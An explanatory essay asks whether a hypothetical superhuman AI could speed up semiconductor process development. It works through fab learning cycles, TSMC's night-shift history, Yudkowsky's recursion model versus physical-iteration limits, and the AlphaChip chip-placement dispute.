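# Could superhuman AI shorten semiconductor process development?

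## What process development is and why it takes years

A semiconductor chip is a piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and the wiring between them. A fab, or chip factory, makes hundreds of chips on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by adding and removing layers of material. The full sequence of manufacturing steps is called the *process*, and each new generation of it is a *node*. Companies sell nodes under names such as "3-nanometre" or "2-nanometre", which are now labels more than measurements. Process development is the work of getting a new process to function, and then making it reliable enough that the company can sell most of the chips on a wafer.

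AI systems run on chips from the newest nodes, so the speed of process development partly determines how fast AI hardware improves. If a very capable AI could shorten the work, better chips would arrive sooner and help produce a better AI, which might shorten the next round of development. If it could not, hardware would slow this feedback loop however fast the software improved.

### One wafer's route through the fab

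Chipmakers process a wafer in rounds. In a typical round, one machine deposits a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator, over the whole surface, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography scanner then prints a pattern into the resist by shining ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer. Developing the resist leaves some parts of the film covered and others bare, and an etcher removes the bare parts. Other machines strip off the remaining resist, clean the wafer and polish it flat. Some rounds also include shooting foreign atoms into the silicon to change its electrical behaviour, or heating the wafer in a furnace. Each machine, called a *tool*, follows a *recipe* of settings for its step, such as gas flows, power, pressure and temperature.

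Between these steps the wafer goes through metrology, which measures the dimensions and films on it, and inspection, which looks for defects. The next round then begins with another material and another mask, often on the same tools. The actual order is less regular than this. A tutorial on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated about how wafers move through fabs compares the usual flow diagram to a Kafkaesque game in which the player goes round in circles.

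Estimates of the total number of steps vary. The best figure for a recent product comes from Applied Materials, a large maker of fab tools, where Chan and Chandrasekaran (2024) analysed Apple's A17 Pro, a 3-nanometre phone processor, and counted about 1,900 steps. Only about 300 of them leave any material on the chip. The rest define patterns, clean, polish, measure and inspect. Applied Materials sells the tools that lay down materials, so it has a reason to emphasise the 300, but no obvious reason to inflate the 1,900. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* mentions "some 5,000 steps" for modern fabs without giving a source, and that figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The newest generation of chips is more complex still. It uses "gate-all-around" transistors, in which the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off, wraps completely round a stack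 of silicon sheets about 10 nanometres apart. According to Applied Materials (2026), building these transistors takes more than 500 steps, before any wiring.

The number of mask layers is the other common measure, but the public figures are imprecise. In *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5*, McLellan (2020) estimated by eye from an unlabelled bar chart that the 5-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest maker of advanced logic chips, uses about 75 masks. He also cited a cost modeller's figure of about 70. TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* gives 81. For later nodes, the trade press mostly reports only the layers that need EUV lithography, which prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using scanners made only by ASML of the Netherlands. TSMC's first 3-nanometre process had about 25 such layers, according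 to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, and TrendForce reports that Samsung's 2-nanometre process has a number in the high twenties.

A single layer of wiring can take three EUV exposures and more than 40 steps, as in an Intel scheme that SemiAnalysis describes. Design changes can reduce the count. Intel's newest process, 18A, moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front. Intel (2026) says this cut masks by up to 44% and steps by up to 42% at two of the lowest wiring layers.

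A wafer takes months to pass through a fab, and this calendar time is called the *cycle time*. SEMI, the industry's trade association, has described a very large fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month on a 1,500-step route and finishes them four months later. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for 2-nanometre production. Wafers spend most of the cycle time waiting for a free tool, and engineers usually quote it in days per mask layer.

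### Design, process and capacity

News about faster progress in chips often conflates three kinds of work. Chip design decides what circuits a chip contains and where every transistor and wire goes, within rules that the fab supplies in a "process design kit". It ends at tape-out, when the designers send off the finished design for mask-making and manufacture. Nearly all of it happens on computers, and AI tools already do some of it. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, distinguishes the time needed to produce a candidate design from the time needed to establish that it is correct and the time needed to make the physical chip, and warns that shortening the first may only leave the other two as the limits. Ishimaru, of the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, puts the whole path of a specialised chip, from concept to shipment, at about three years, and the making of the wafer at nearly six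 months, which is longer than the four months given above. Rapidus markets itself on speed, which may bias the figure.

Process development produces the manufacturing process that chip designers design for. One process serves many chips, and a company can acquire it from elsewhere. Rapidus's 2-nanometre process, for example, derives from one that IBM announced in 2021. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 150 Rapidus engineers went to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, during 2023 and 2024 to learn the process, while Rapidus was still building its own fab in Hokkaido.

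Adding capacity means building fabs and filling them with tools. *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), from the American industry association SIA, gives 18 to 24 months as the average for a new fab. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*, TSMC broke ground on Fab 18, its 5-nanometre site, in January 2018 and began installing more than 1,300 tools a year later, which took only eight months. Added capacity lets a company make more wafers with a process but doesn't itself improve the transistor. It can still help development, because more wafers provide more data about what goes wrong, and Tom's Hardware suggests that TSMC may learn faster by starting up several fabs at once.

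### The stages of a node

TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, is a good example because it is recent and the late stages of its development are public. It was TSMC's first process with gate-all-around transistors.

Early research comes first, and it is slow. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper sceptical of fast AI progress, lists the time from first prototype to mass production for several famous advances. Strained silicon took about 12 years, immersion lithography 18, the tri-gate transistor 24 and the hafnium oxide gate insulator 40. The paper describes these as simply the examples that came to mind. The times are also counted from the first laboratory device, when perhaps nobody was trying to make a product. The list therefore supports little more than the claim that this stage often takes more than a decade.

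The next stage is integration, in which engineers choose among the ideas and make all the steps work together on one wafer. Foundries, the companies that manufacture other firms' designs, seldom announce when it begins, so its length is partly a guess. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to Initiate 1.4nm Process Technology R&D* relayed a rumour, apparently from 2022, that TSMC was about to move the team behind its 3-nanometre process to the 1.4-nanometre one. TSMC plans volume production of that process, A14, for late 2028. If the rumour was right, a node takes roughly six years from when the team starts work to volume production, and integration takes four or five of those years. N2 probably took about as long.

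Customers start designing for a new process before integration is finished. TechSpot reports that customers had version 0.5 of the design kit for Intel's upcoming 14A process in 2026, though volume manufacturing is due in 2029. A process can also be years from mass production when its first transistors work. Converge Digest reports that Rapidus had working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025, twelve days after its first batch of wafers entered the line. The company's target for mass production is 2027.

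Next comes the yield ramp. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it starts low on a new process. The ramp begins with "risk production", in which the fab makes chips in larger numbers while still refining the process. TechSpot reported that Intel was moving from hundreds of wafers at a time to thousands when its 18A process reached this stage. Risk production for TSMC's N2 process lasted about a year. In remarks reproduced by Allcom, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had promised risk production at the end of 2024 and volume production towards the end of 2025. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025) confirmed the second date. Risk production for TSMC's 5-nanometre process also lasted about a year, from March 2019 to the first half of 2020.

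Development continues into volume production, the last stage, as fabs keep adjusting recipes and yields keep rising. TSMC planned to make N2 at five facilities within the node's first year. Tom's Hardware estimates that this would bring N2 output to around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

TSMC's N2 process came three years after N3, its 3-nanometre process. The usual gap had been two years, and N3 had also taken longer than that. Because a node takes six years to develop and a new one arrives every two or three years, a leading chipmaker has two or three generations in development at any moment.

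### One learning cycle

Integration and the ramp consist mostly of repeated *learning cycles*, in which engineers choose a change, run wafers, measure them, and decide what to change next.

Suppose that the transistors on a batch of test wafers leak current. Engineers compare the electrical results with everything they recorded about those wafers on the way through, and come to suspect the isolation trenches, narrow grooves full of silicon oxide that keep neighbouring transistors apart. Somebody proposes a denser oxide and works out a new recipe for the tool that deposits it. A pod of 25 wafers goes into the line. About half of them get the new recipe and the others the old one, with everything else the same, since otherwise nobody could tell the effect of the recipe from the ordinary drift of the tools. (No two tools are identical, as Jones and Abbas, in *Artificial Intelligence in Semiconductor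 Manufacturing*, point out, even when their maker meant them to be.)

The wafers then continue through the fab with the others. Metrology tools measure the film's thickness after polishing, the depth of features after etching and the width of lines after lithography. At the end, fine probes touch contact pads on each chip to test it electrically. The engineers compare the results from the two halves of the pod. They may adopt the recipe, adjust it and repeat the experiment, or find that the oxide was not the problem.

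If the result of an experiment can only be seen on a finished wafer, each round of experiments lasts at least as long as the cycle time. At 120 days, that allows three rounds a year. In practice, development teams work faster than this by running many experiments side by side, starting the next before the last has finished, and using *short loops*, test runs of only a few steps that give results in a fraction of the time. Rapidus has gone further and built its fab to process wafers one at a time. Rapidus (2025) describes adjusting the process for one wafer, inspecting that wafer and, if the change worked, applying it to the wafers that follow.

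Short loops cannot test everything, however, because a deposited film can look perfect by itself and still ruin a transistor. *India's Rise in Nanoelectronics Research*, a 2020 paper advocating a national development centre, argues that nobody can properly test an innovation in one step without first paying for the baseline process of 200 or more steps around it. Leading-edge baselines are now several times longer.

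### Why a change fails hundreds of steps later

A fab cuts and fills the trenches early, and measurements that day may show nothing wrong. But Applied Materials explains that each later step can remove a little of the oxide, until it no longer isolates neighbouring transistors properly and they slow each other down. A new recipe that left the oxide slightly softer could pass every check at the trench step. The damage would show only in electrical tests months later, and engineers would then have to work out whether to blame the film or one of the many steps that wore it away. Applied Materials sells a remedy, a cap of tougher silicon nitride on top of the oxide, but this adds another step, which has to run at low temperature to avoid harming what lies beneath.

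Stress accumulates in a similar way. In memory chips with hundreds of stacked layers, each film pulls slightly on the wafer until it bends, even if no single film is faulty. Holes in the upper part of the stack then no longer line up with those below, according to SemiAnalysis.

Steps also share tolerances. In an interview that SEMI published when EUV was about to enter production, Neeraj Khanna of the measurement company KLA-Tencor said that advanced chips could tolerate a misalignment of only about 2.5 nanometres between layers. If some layers were printed on EUV scanners and the rest on older ones, the mismatch between machines alone could take up 60 to 100 percent of that allowance. Improving one layer can therefore use up the margin that neighbouring layers need.

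A process change meant to fix one part of a chip can also affect another. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) describes a chip for a particle-physics detector whose memory had a timing fault. The team tried wafers from modified processes, one of which gave faster transistors, but the behavior of the analog circuits, which handle continuous signals, changed too. The team had to change the pass limits of its wafer tests and worried that the fast-transistor wafers might not be usable. By then the fab had already made 300 of the 700 planned wafers with the original process.

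### What a superhuman AI could do

The superhuman AI considered here is hypothetical. It outdoes the best engineers at all work done on a computer, runs faster than they do and exists in as many copies as its owners can afford to run. It can therefore design experiments, write recipes, run simulations, schedule the fab's traffic and read every measurement the fab has stored. But it can do physical work only through the machines that fabs already have. Supposing that it also invented better machines would be a stronger assumption, and those machines would still have to be built. Faced with the leaking transistors, this AI might suspect the oxide within minutes of the first electrical results and have a new recipe ready straight away, but the 25 wafers would still have to go through the line.

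## Whether faster thinking would mean faster chips

If thinking were all that took time, better chips would lead to better AI, which would develop the next chips faster, so each generation would arrive sooner than the last. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this the chip technology feedback loop in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, worked out its mathematics much earlier, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Under his assumptions, chips become infinitely fast in about three years. He knew this could not happen, and how much a superhuman AI could shorten process development depends largely on which of his assumptions fails first.

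### Using faster computers and being one

Yudkowsky begins with the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year. He now earns $100,500 a year, and his total earnings still grow linearly. If he reinvested the interest, and then the interest on the interest, the total would grow exponentially. To tell the two situations apart, Yudkowsky suggests adding money to the account and seeing how much the rate of earning changes.

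He then applied the test to Intel. One reader kept telling him that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was already self-reinforcing because Intel's engineers used computers at work. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the engineers received computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so that they could not copy the technology, or had to use machines from 1998. He guessed that very little would change. If computing speed normally doubled in 18 months, it might double in 17 with the better machines and in 19 with the older ones.

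He had never worked at Intel and invited correction. A commenter called Jed, who had spent two years on the process engineering side there, replied that chip design leaned heavily on physical simulation, so computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles run hundreds of times faster. But he wrote that process development needs a lot of physical experiments, many of which would go no faster, and so he assumed no speed-up there at all. That guess was deliberately conservative, and Jed had never been a process designer, so it isn't worth much as a number. But his comment is an early statement, from inside the industry, of the difference between designing a chip and developing the process that makes it.

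Yudkowsky next supposed that the engineers were themselves programs, running on the chips their own company made. (He imagined human minds copied into software.) When chips get twice as fast, these engineers think twice as fast, and the next doubling takes them nine months instead of 18. The one after that takes four and a half months. The series never ends, but its sum is finite:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

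The continuous version needs a little calculus. Let t be calendar time and s the speed of computers. Historically s has grown exponentially, which in suitable units is

s = e^t

Human engineers think at a constant speed, so this record fits two explanations equally well. Progress may depend on calendar time, or it may depend on y, the total thinking time that engineers have put in. For humans, t and y are the same number. Engineers who run on their own chips build up thinking time at the speed of the chips, so for them the two come apart. If progress depends on thinking time, then s = e^y, and

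dy/dt = s = e^y

Moving the y terms to one side gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point, and so

y = −ln(C − t)

The speed of the chips is then s = 1/(C − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches C. With an 18-month doubling time, C is about 26 months. The series gave 36 months because the engineers in it speed up only at the end of each doubling, while in the equation they speed up continuously.

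The test gives a very different answer here than it did for Intel. If engineers running as software get chips from six doublings ahead, they make progress 2^6, or 64, times as fast in calendar time. Yudkowsky did not take the infinite result literally, since known physics does not allow endless computation in a finite time. He also pointed out that the software engineers would still run into every obstacle that human engineers would. If chips would have stalled for ten years in our world, the software engineers would be stuck for ten years of their own thinking time, which is less than two months at 64 times human speed.

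At 17, Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking what happens to Moore's law when computers do the research, but he never offered the idea as a forecast. In *Singularity* (1998), a mailing-list reply to the economist Robin Hanson, he called it an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario. In 2008 he added that it dealt only with faster minds, when smarter ones were the interesting case. For chips, the bigger problem is an assumption he stated in passing, that robotics would improve on the same curve and give the engineers fast hands and sensors. He wrote that if hands and sensors turned out to be the limit, the equation should use the curve for their improvement instead, but he did not say what that curve looked like.

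### Fast minds and slow instruments

A couple of months earlier, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had published *Thinkism* (2008) on his blog, The Technium. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without any work in the physical world. He objected that experiments take calendar time and that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster, but someone still has to check them against the real process, at the speed that process runs.

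A much better physicist might find something new in old collider data, and a much better process engineer might find the cause of a fault in measurements the fab took last year, so "nothing new" goes too far. Kelly himself expected a superhuman AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly. But only some questions can be answered from stored data, and the rest need an experiment.

Yudkowsky (2013) argued both sides of this objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He granted that instruments have improved more slowly than computers. If both trends continued, fast-thinking researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for clumsy robotic hands. High-energy physicists already have to wait for accelerators, and doubling the speed at which astronomers think would help them little because telescope time is limited. Mathematics, by contrast, is limited only by thought.

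He suggested finding out which kind a field is by checking whether its laboratories close at night. If they close so that the researchers can sleep, then researchers who needed no sleep would speed up the work, and the limit is human thinking. At an accelerator or a large telescope, every minute of machine time is scheduled, including at night. Since most laboratories do close, he concluded that instruments do not limit most research. The test is rough, because some laboratories close while an experiment runs unattended, and others close because nobody will pay for a night shift. It also shows only whether people cause some of the delay, and gives little indication of how much.

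He next argued that nobody had much reason to build faster instruments while slow human brains held research back, but that money would flow into better machines once fast minds were waiting on them. Building a machine takes longer than rewriting a program, though, and he compared this delay to one in nuclear physics. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. This small fraction slowed the reaction so much that the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to sustain the same multiplication per generation, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Building new instruments could slow an AI's progress in the same way, even if it made up very little of the total work.

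Yudkowsky still doubted that the wait would be long. He asked readers to picture an entire fast-thinking civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, drawing every inference it could from its data and looking for the quickest way to get better tools for acting on the physical world. His example was to predict how proteins fold, order custom proteins by post and build molecular machines out of them. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold have since become very good at predicting protein structures. No molecular factories have followed, but no superhuman AI has been available to attempt them. The AI considered here could not take that route, because it has only the machines that fabs already own.

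In the same paper Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer thought Moore's law would "play much of a role" in an AI's self-improvement. He expected better algorithms to matter more than better hardware. He also thought an AI would spread onto existing chips rather than wait for a new generation from "Intel-style factories", and would make such a slow investment only when it had run out of other options. He was predicting what an AI would do first, and he accepted that making new chips is slow without examining how slow it has to be. The AI systems built since 2013 have needed enormous numbers of new chips, which makes the hardware route look more important than he expected.

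### The night shift at TSMC

Fabs run production day and night because their tools lose value so fast that owners can't afford to leave them idle. This suggests that equipment limits production more than people's working hours do. But wafers for development have often moved more slowly because they had to wait for people.

Shang-Yi Chiang joined TSMC in 1997 to run its research and development, and represented the company on the board of Sematech, an industry research consortium. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), he recalls a dinner at which board members from rival and customer companies asked him how TSMC could develop a process generation in one to one and a half years when everybody else took two. He thought one of them was hinting that TSMC stole technology.

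Chiang answered by describing learning cycles. Developing a process generation then took about six, not counting short loops. His engineers worked three shifts, so their test wafers moved 24 hours a day. His rivals' engineers worked one shift, so their wafers moved for only eight. Because his wafers moved three times as fast, he said, he would win "even if you are twice smarter than me". Motorola's head of semiconductor research and manufacturing was so impressed that he gathered about 20 of his managers from around the world to hear the same story.

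Chiang's three-to-one claim needs some discounting. He admitted that it was a little exaggerated, because people get less done at night, and that Hewlett-Packard, his former employer and the slow company he knew best, was not a good benchmark. The schedules also suggest a smaller speedup. Six cycles in two years is four months per cycle. At three times that speed, TSMC's cycles would have taken about six weeks, but a generation in one to one and a half years means two to three months per cycle. Either the wafers did not move three times as fast, or a good part of each cycle had nothing to do with moving wafers.

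Chiang's story supports both sides of the larger question. It illustrates the view that the speed of the wafers matters more than the brilliance of the engineers, but the rivals' wafers were slower because their engineers had gone home. An AI that never sleeps would have given those companies much of TSMC's advantage at once, except for the repairs, which had to be done by hand. Chiang said that when a tool broke at two in the morning, TSMC phoned an equipment engineer, who came in and fixed it, while an American fab waited until the next day.

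TSMC went further for its 10-nanometre process. Liu reported in *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal* (2014) that the company had put more than 400 research and development specialists on three shifts in its "Night Hawk Program". They received 30% more base pay than their colleagues and 50% larger bonuses. TSMC aimed to get ahead of Intel within two years. Morris Chang, its chairman, told shareholders in June 2014 that the first tape-outs with a major customer would come in about a year, and the company planned general production for 2016.

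According to *Technology Leadership*, a chapter of TSMC's 2016 annual report, customers' tape-outs began in the first quarter of 2016, more than half a year later than Chang had suggested. Production began to ramp up in the fourth quarter, just within the planned year. No second team worked ordinary hours on the same process, so nobody outside the company can say how many months the night shifts saved. The high pay does show that TSMC valued continuous engineering highly. A chipmaker that already works this way has some of the gain that a tireless AI would bring. The remaining gain would come from the AI working equally well at any hour, while night-shift engineers get tired, plus any gain from the AI being better at the work.

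### The physical-iteration argument

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States, applies Kelly's objection to chips. The engineer imagines an AI that can do all office work done on a computer at ten times human speed, and concludes that it would raise the growth of chip production only modestly. Most of the piece is about how many chips the world can make, but one part covers getting a leading-edge process to yield, which the engineer says has historically taken one to two years of learning cycles. The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in the piece's account of the bottlenecks and calls the overall estimate a guess.

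Put generally, the argument that AI can shorten process development only modestly needs four premises:

1. Calculation cannot replace most of the evidence that comes from real wafers.
2. Rounds of experiments have to follow one another, and even a superb engineer could not skip many of them.
3. Each round has a long minimum duration, because wafers move through the fab at the speed of its machines.
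4. New processes often have to wait for new tools.

The Samsung engineer believes that calculation cannot replace wafers, for several reasons. A changed setting at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. A single defect can have several causes at once, and the fab's sensors may not record the signal needed to tell them apart. Some failures appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. Engineers also cannot simulate a kind of defect that no one has seen before.

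Chiang had an expensive example of this last problem. In the late 1990s, TSMC tried a new insulating glass between the metal wires in its 0.18-micron process. Machines spun the glass onto the wafer as a liquid, which was cheaper than depositing it from a gas and left a flatter surface. It passed every reliability test in development, but chips began to fail once volume production started. The team worked through Christmas and Chinese New Year to put the old material back. Chiang later learned that Texas Instruments had made the same mistake with the same glass. Since tests on real wafers missed the fault, a simulation built on the knowledge of the time would surely have missed it too.

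What happened next gives more reason to think an AI could help. When the 0.13-micron process needed a new insulator, Chiang refused to use another spun-on material and chose one that machines deposit from a gas. IBM and its partners chose a spun-on one, which turned out to have reliability problems. By Chiang's account, TSMC became the first company to ship wafers that combined copper wiring with the new class of insulators. Because of its earlier failure, TSMC avoided a second one, in a different material, a generation later. An engineer who remembered every failure in a company's history, and could see the pattern in them, might need far fewer wafers than one who had to learn each lesson from scratch.

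A simulation could save time without predicting yield exactly. If it can identify which three of ten candidate recipes are worth trying, it removes wafer runs, even if it is very bad at predicting how the finished chips will perform. The engineer at Samsung sets a higher bar than necessary. This engineer would reconsider if an AI could predict yield accurately without running wafers, and thinks that would take an essentially perfect simulation of physics at the nanometre scale.

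The case for running experiments in successive rounds is mostly common sense. Engineers choose the second experiment based on the results of the first, so to run both at once they would have to prepare for every result the first might give. If there are ten possibilities at each stage, combining two rounds into one means testing 100 combinations, and combining four means testing 10,000. Yudkowsky found support for this in Intel's hiring. Intel was spending about 17% of its sales on research and development, and could have afforded, with some pain, to double its research staff. It didn't, which suggested to him that most of the discoveries Intel needed could only come after the ones it was already making. But Intel may have been waiting for discoveries from outside the company, as the researcher Carl Shulman suggested to him, and doubling the number of engineers in the same fab would not have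 doubled the supply of wafers.

Even if the rounds must run in order, their number is not fixed. Jed's reply to *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes an Intel colleague who worked out how to watch a running chip through a scanning electron microscope. The charges in the chip's circuits disturb the microscope's beam, and he wrote software that turned the disturbances into a picture of the circuits at work. This let him find the source of serious process faults that nobody had been able to diagnose. The microscope already existed, so he needed only an idea and some code, both of which a superhuman AI could supply. Each correct diagnosis saves the wafers the fab would have used on wrong ones.

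The argument's premise that a round takes a long time concerns the minimum duration. The Samsung engineer says a single run can take up to months, in line with the 120 days typical of 2-nanometre production. But most of that time is spent waiting, so the usual duration is a poor guide to the minimum.

The engineer's evidence on tools is mainly about quantity. ASML can build only so many EUV scanners, and assembling one takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation in the fab. This matters a great deal for adding capacity, but a development team needs only a few tools, so more copies of the current scanner would not help it much. The team is held up when a process depends on a kind of machine that no one has finished inventing, because it has to wait for another company to develop the machine through its own rounds of prototypes.

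### Counting the rounds

A simple formula puts the four premises together. The time T that it takes to develop a process is

T = N × (thinking + wafer run + measurement) + tool delay

N is the number of rounds that must run in sequence, however many experiments run in parallel within each. "Thinking" covers only the time when the next wafers are waiting for engineers to decide something, so analysis they do while wafers are moving adds no time. "Tool delay" likewise covers only the time when development is stopped for lack of a machine.

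With no tool delay, 10 rounds of 3 weeks of thinking, 10 weeks in the fab and 1 week of measurement would take 140 weeks, or a little under three years. These are round numbers for illustration, not any company's figures.

| Case | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 10 | 14 | 140 |
| Instant thinking | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| Half the rounds, human thinking speed | 5 | 14 | 70 |
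| Half the rounds, instant thinking | 5 | 11 | 55 |
| Half the rounds, instant thinking, wafer runs twice as fast | 5 | 6 | 30 |

Infinitely fast thinking would save only 21% of the time, because thinking took up only 21% of it. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Most of the saving comes from the first tenfold speedup over human thinking, which would bring the total down to 113 weeks. Going from ten times to a million times would save only about three more weeks.

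Halving the number of rounds saves 70 weeks even if the AI thinks no faster than a person, so an AI's judgement about which wafers to run matters more to process development than its speed. The effect of better judgement is also the hardest part to estimate. Although engineers can measure how long a wafer run takes, nobody knows how many rounds the best possible engineer would need.

Chiang's boast at the Sematech dinner holds up arithmetically if "twice smarter" means needing half as many rounds and each of his rivals' rounds took three times as long as TSMC's. Where TSMC needed six rounds, its rivals would need three, but those three would take as long as nine of TSMC's. If the rivals' rounds took only about twice as long, as Chiang's own caveat allows, the two would roughly tie.

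Waiting for new tools reduces the speedup from every other improvement. If development has to stop for a year to wait for a new machine, the total in the first row of the table rises to 192 weeks, and the total for half the rounds with instant thinking rises to 107. The AI then makes the work 1.8 times as fast instead of 2.5 times. However capable the AI, development would take at least 52 weeks unless the AI could shorten or avoid the wait for the machine.

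With these numbers, Yudkowsky's infinity also disappears. Suppose the first generation takes 18 months, each generation doubles the AI's speed, and thinking takes the same 21% share as in the example. Thinking then starts at just under four months and halves with each generation, while the other 14 months stay the same. Successive generations take 18, 16.1, 15.1 and 14.6 months and settle at about 14.1, whereas in the original series they take 18, 9 and 4.5. Chips still improve exponentially, somewhat faster than before. The infinity returns only if wafer runs, measurements and tool delays also keep shrinking from one generation to the next, or if the AI keeps finding ways to need fewer rounds.

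## AI in chip design and layout

The argument that physical iteration would limit a superhuman AI is weakest for chip design, which the AI could do about as fast as its hardware allowed. AI has also been used in design for longer than in most other parts of chipmaking, and there is a public record of the results, though engineers still dispute parts of it.

### Arranging the blocks

Late in the design of a chip, engineers know which components it needs and how they connect, and must decide where each one goes. Standard cells are circuits of a few transistors each, and one block of a modern chip can hold millions of them. Macros are much larger ready-made components, mostly memory arrays, and a block may hold a few hundred. Engineers usually place the macros first. Software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires.

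Connected parts of a chip should sit close together, because short wires save power and deliver signals sooner. But if too many wires have to cross the same spot, there isn't room for all of them, and the routing software has to send some on detours. This problem is called congestion. Signals also have to arrive within one tick of the chip's clock. Engineers add up how late all the late signals are and call the sum "total negative slack". They want it to be zero, but moving a memory array to fix one late signal can lengthen many other wires.

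Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best arrangement of macros, so engineers and their software settle for a good one. One standard test block, a small processor called Ariane, has 133 macros. If each could go in any of 1,000 positions, there would be more than 10^390 arrangements.

### How AlphaChip works

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a placement method in *Nature* that Google later named AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error against a score. The preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reported that the macro placements used as the human baseline had taken Google's design team several weeks of repeated attempts. The *Nature* paper reported layouts as good or better in under six hours.

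Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe the procedure in the code that Google released:

1. Software groups the standard cells into clusters, about 800 of them for Ariane's 83,000 cells, and divides the block's area into a grid.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid square.
3. Once the last macro is down, a simpler routine spreads the clusters of standard cells around the macros.
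4. The program computes a "proxy cost" for the whole layout.
5. The network receives the negative of that cost as its reward, adjusts itself to make good layouts more likely, and starts again.

With the weights that Cheng and colleagues used, the cost is

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

where density measures how tightly the parts are packed. The score is a stand-in because the real quality of a layout appears only after commercial software has routed every wire, which is too slow to do after each attempt. It has no term for timing.

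Google's layout network gets no reward until a layout is complete, so it learns little from each attempt. Google therefore trains it on other chip blocks first, and used 20 of them for the main results in *Nature*. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on the Ariane block, an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one produced in six.

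### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip's critics say that older methods, including simulated annealing, which dates from 1983, place macros better. Simulated annealing starts with any arrangement and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the score and, early on, many that worsen it, so that it doesn't get stuck in a mediocre arrangement. It accepts fewer bad changes as the run goes on, much as a metal settles while it cools.

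In 2022 a second team inside Google reported that well-implemented annealing beat the *Nature* method. Google declined to publish the work after an internal committee found that its experiments did not support its conclusions. Cheng and Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's released code and presented similar doubts at a conference in 2023. Igor Markov, a member of the second team, then combined both sets of results in a critical article. Few of those involved were neutral, since Kahng had co-written RePlAce, a program that Google said it had beaten, and Markov had moved to Synopsys, which sells competing software.

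Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not really tested their method. They said that the group had skipped the pre-training, which Goldie compared to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go program, before it had seen a game of Go, and that it had used a twentieth as many computer processes to generate practice layouts, stopped training too early and chosen blocks for 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, when Google designs for 7 nanometres and below. *Nature* also investigated, and in September 2024 it published an addendum and let the Google paper stand.

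These objections were reasonable, and the San Diego group addressed most of them. For the current version of its paper, from late 2025, the group started from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, ran ten times as many practice processes as before, trained for twice the recommended time and added 7-nanometre test blocks. On one of these blocks, Google's own version of Ariane, the group got a better score than Google had published, so it was probably running the program correctly. The results below are for the largest of the group's three open-source designs, with 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells, at 7 nanometres.

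| Method | Total wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 27.2 | 1,402 | 629 | 113 hours on 8 GPUs and 576 processor threads |
| Simulated annealing | 26.9 | 1,402 | 941 | 10 hours on 80 threads |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 23.3 | 1,343 | 225 | about 1 hour on 8 threads |
| Human expert | 24.6 | 1,354 | 193 | under 12 hours |

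The group tested three designs on three processes. Annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, but AlphaChip had less total lateness in slightly more than half of them. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs. The placer from Cadence, a major chip-design software company, produced the shortest wires in almost every case.

Goldie and colleagues had also objected that a closed commercial program released years later might have borrowed from AlphaChip. The San Diego group reran one block with the 2019 version of Cadence's program, which came before Google's first preprint. The wires in Cadence's layout were still 13% shorter than in AlphaChip's, though AlphaChip's timing was a little better.

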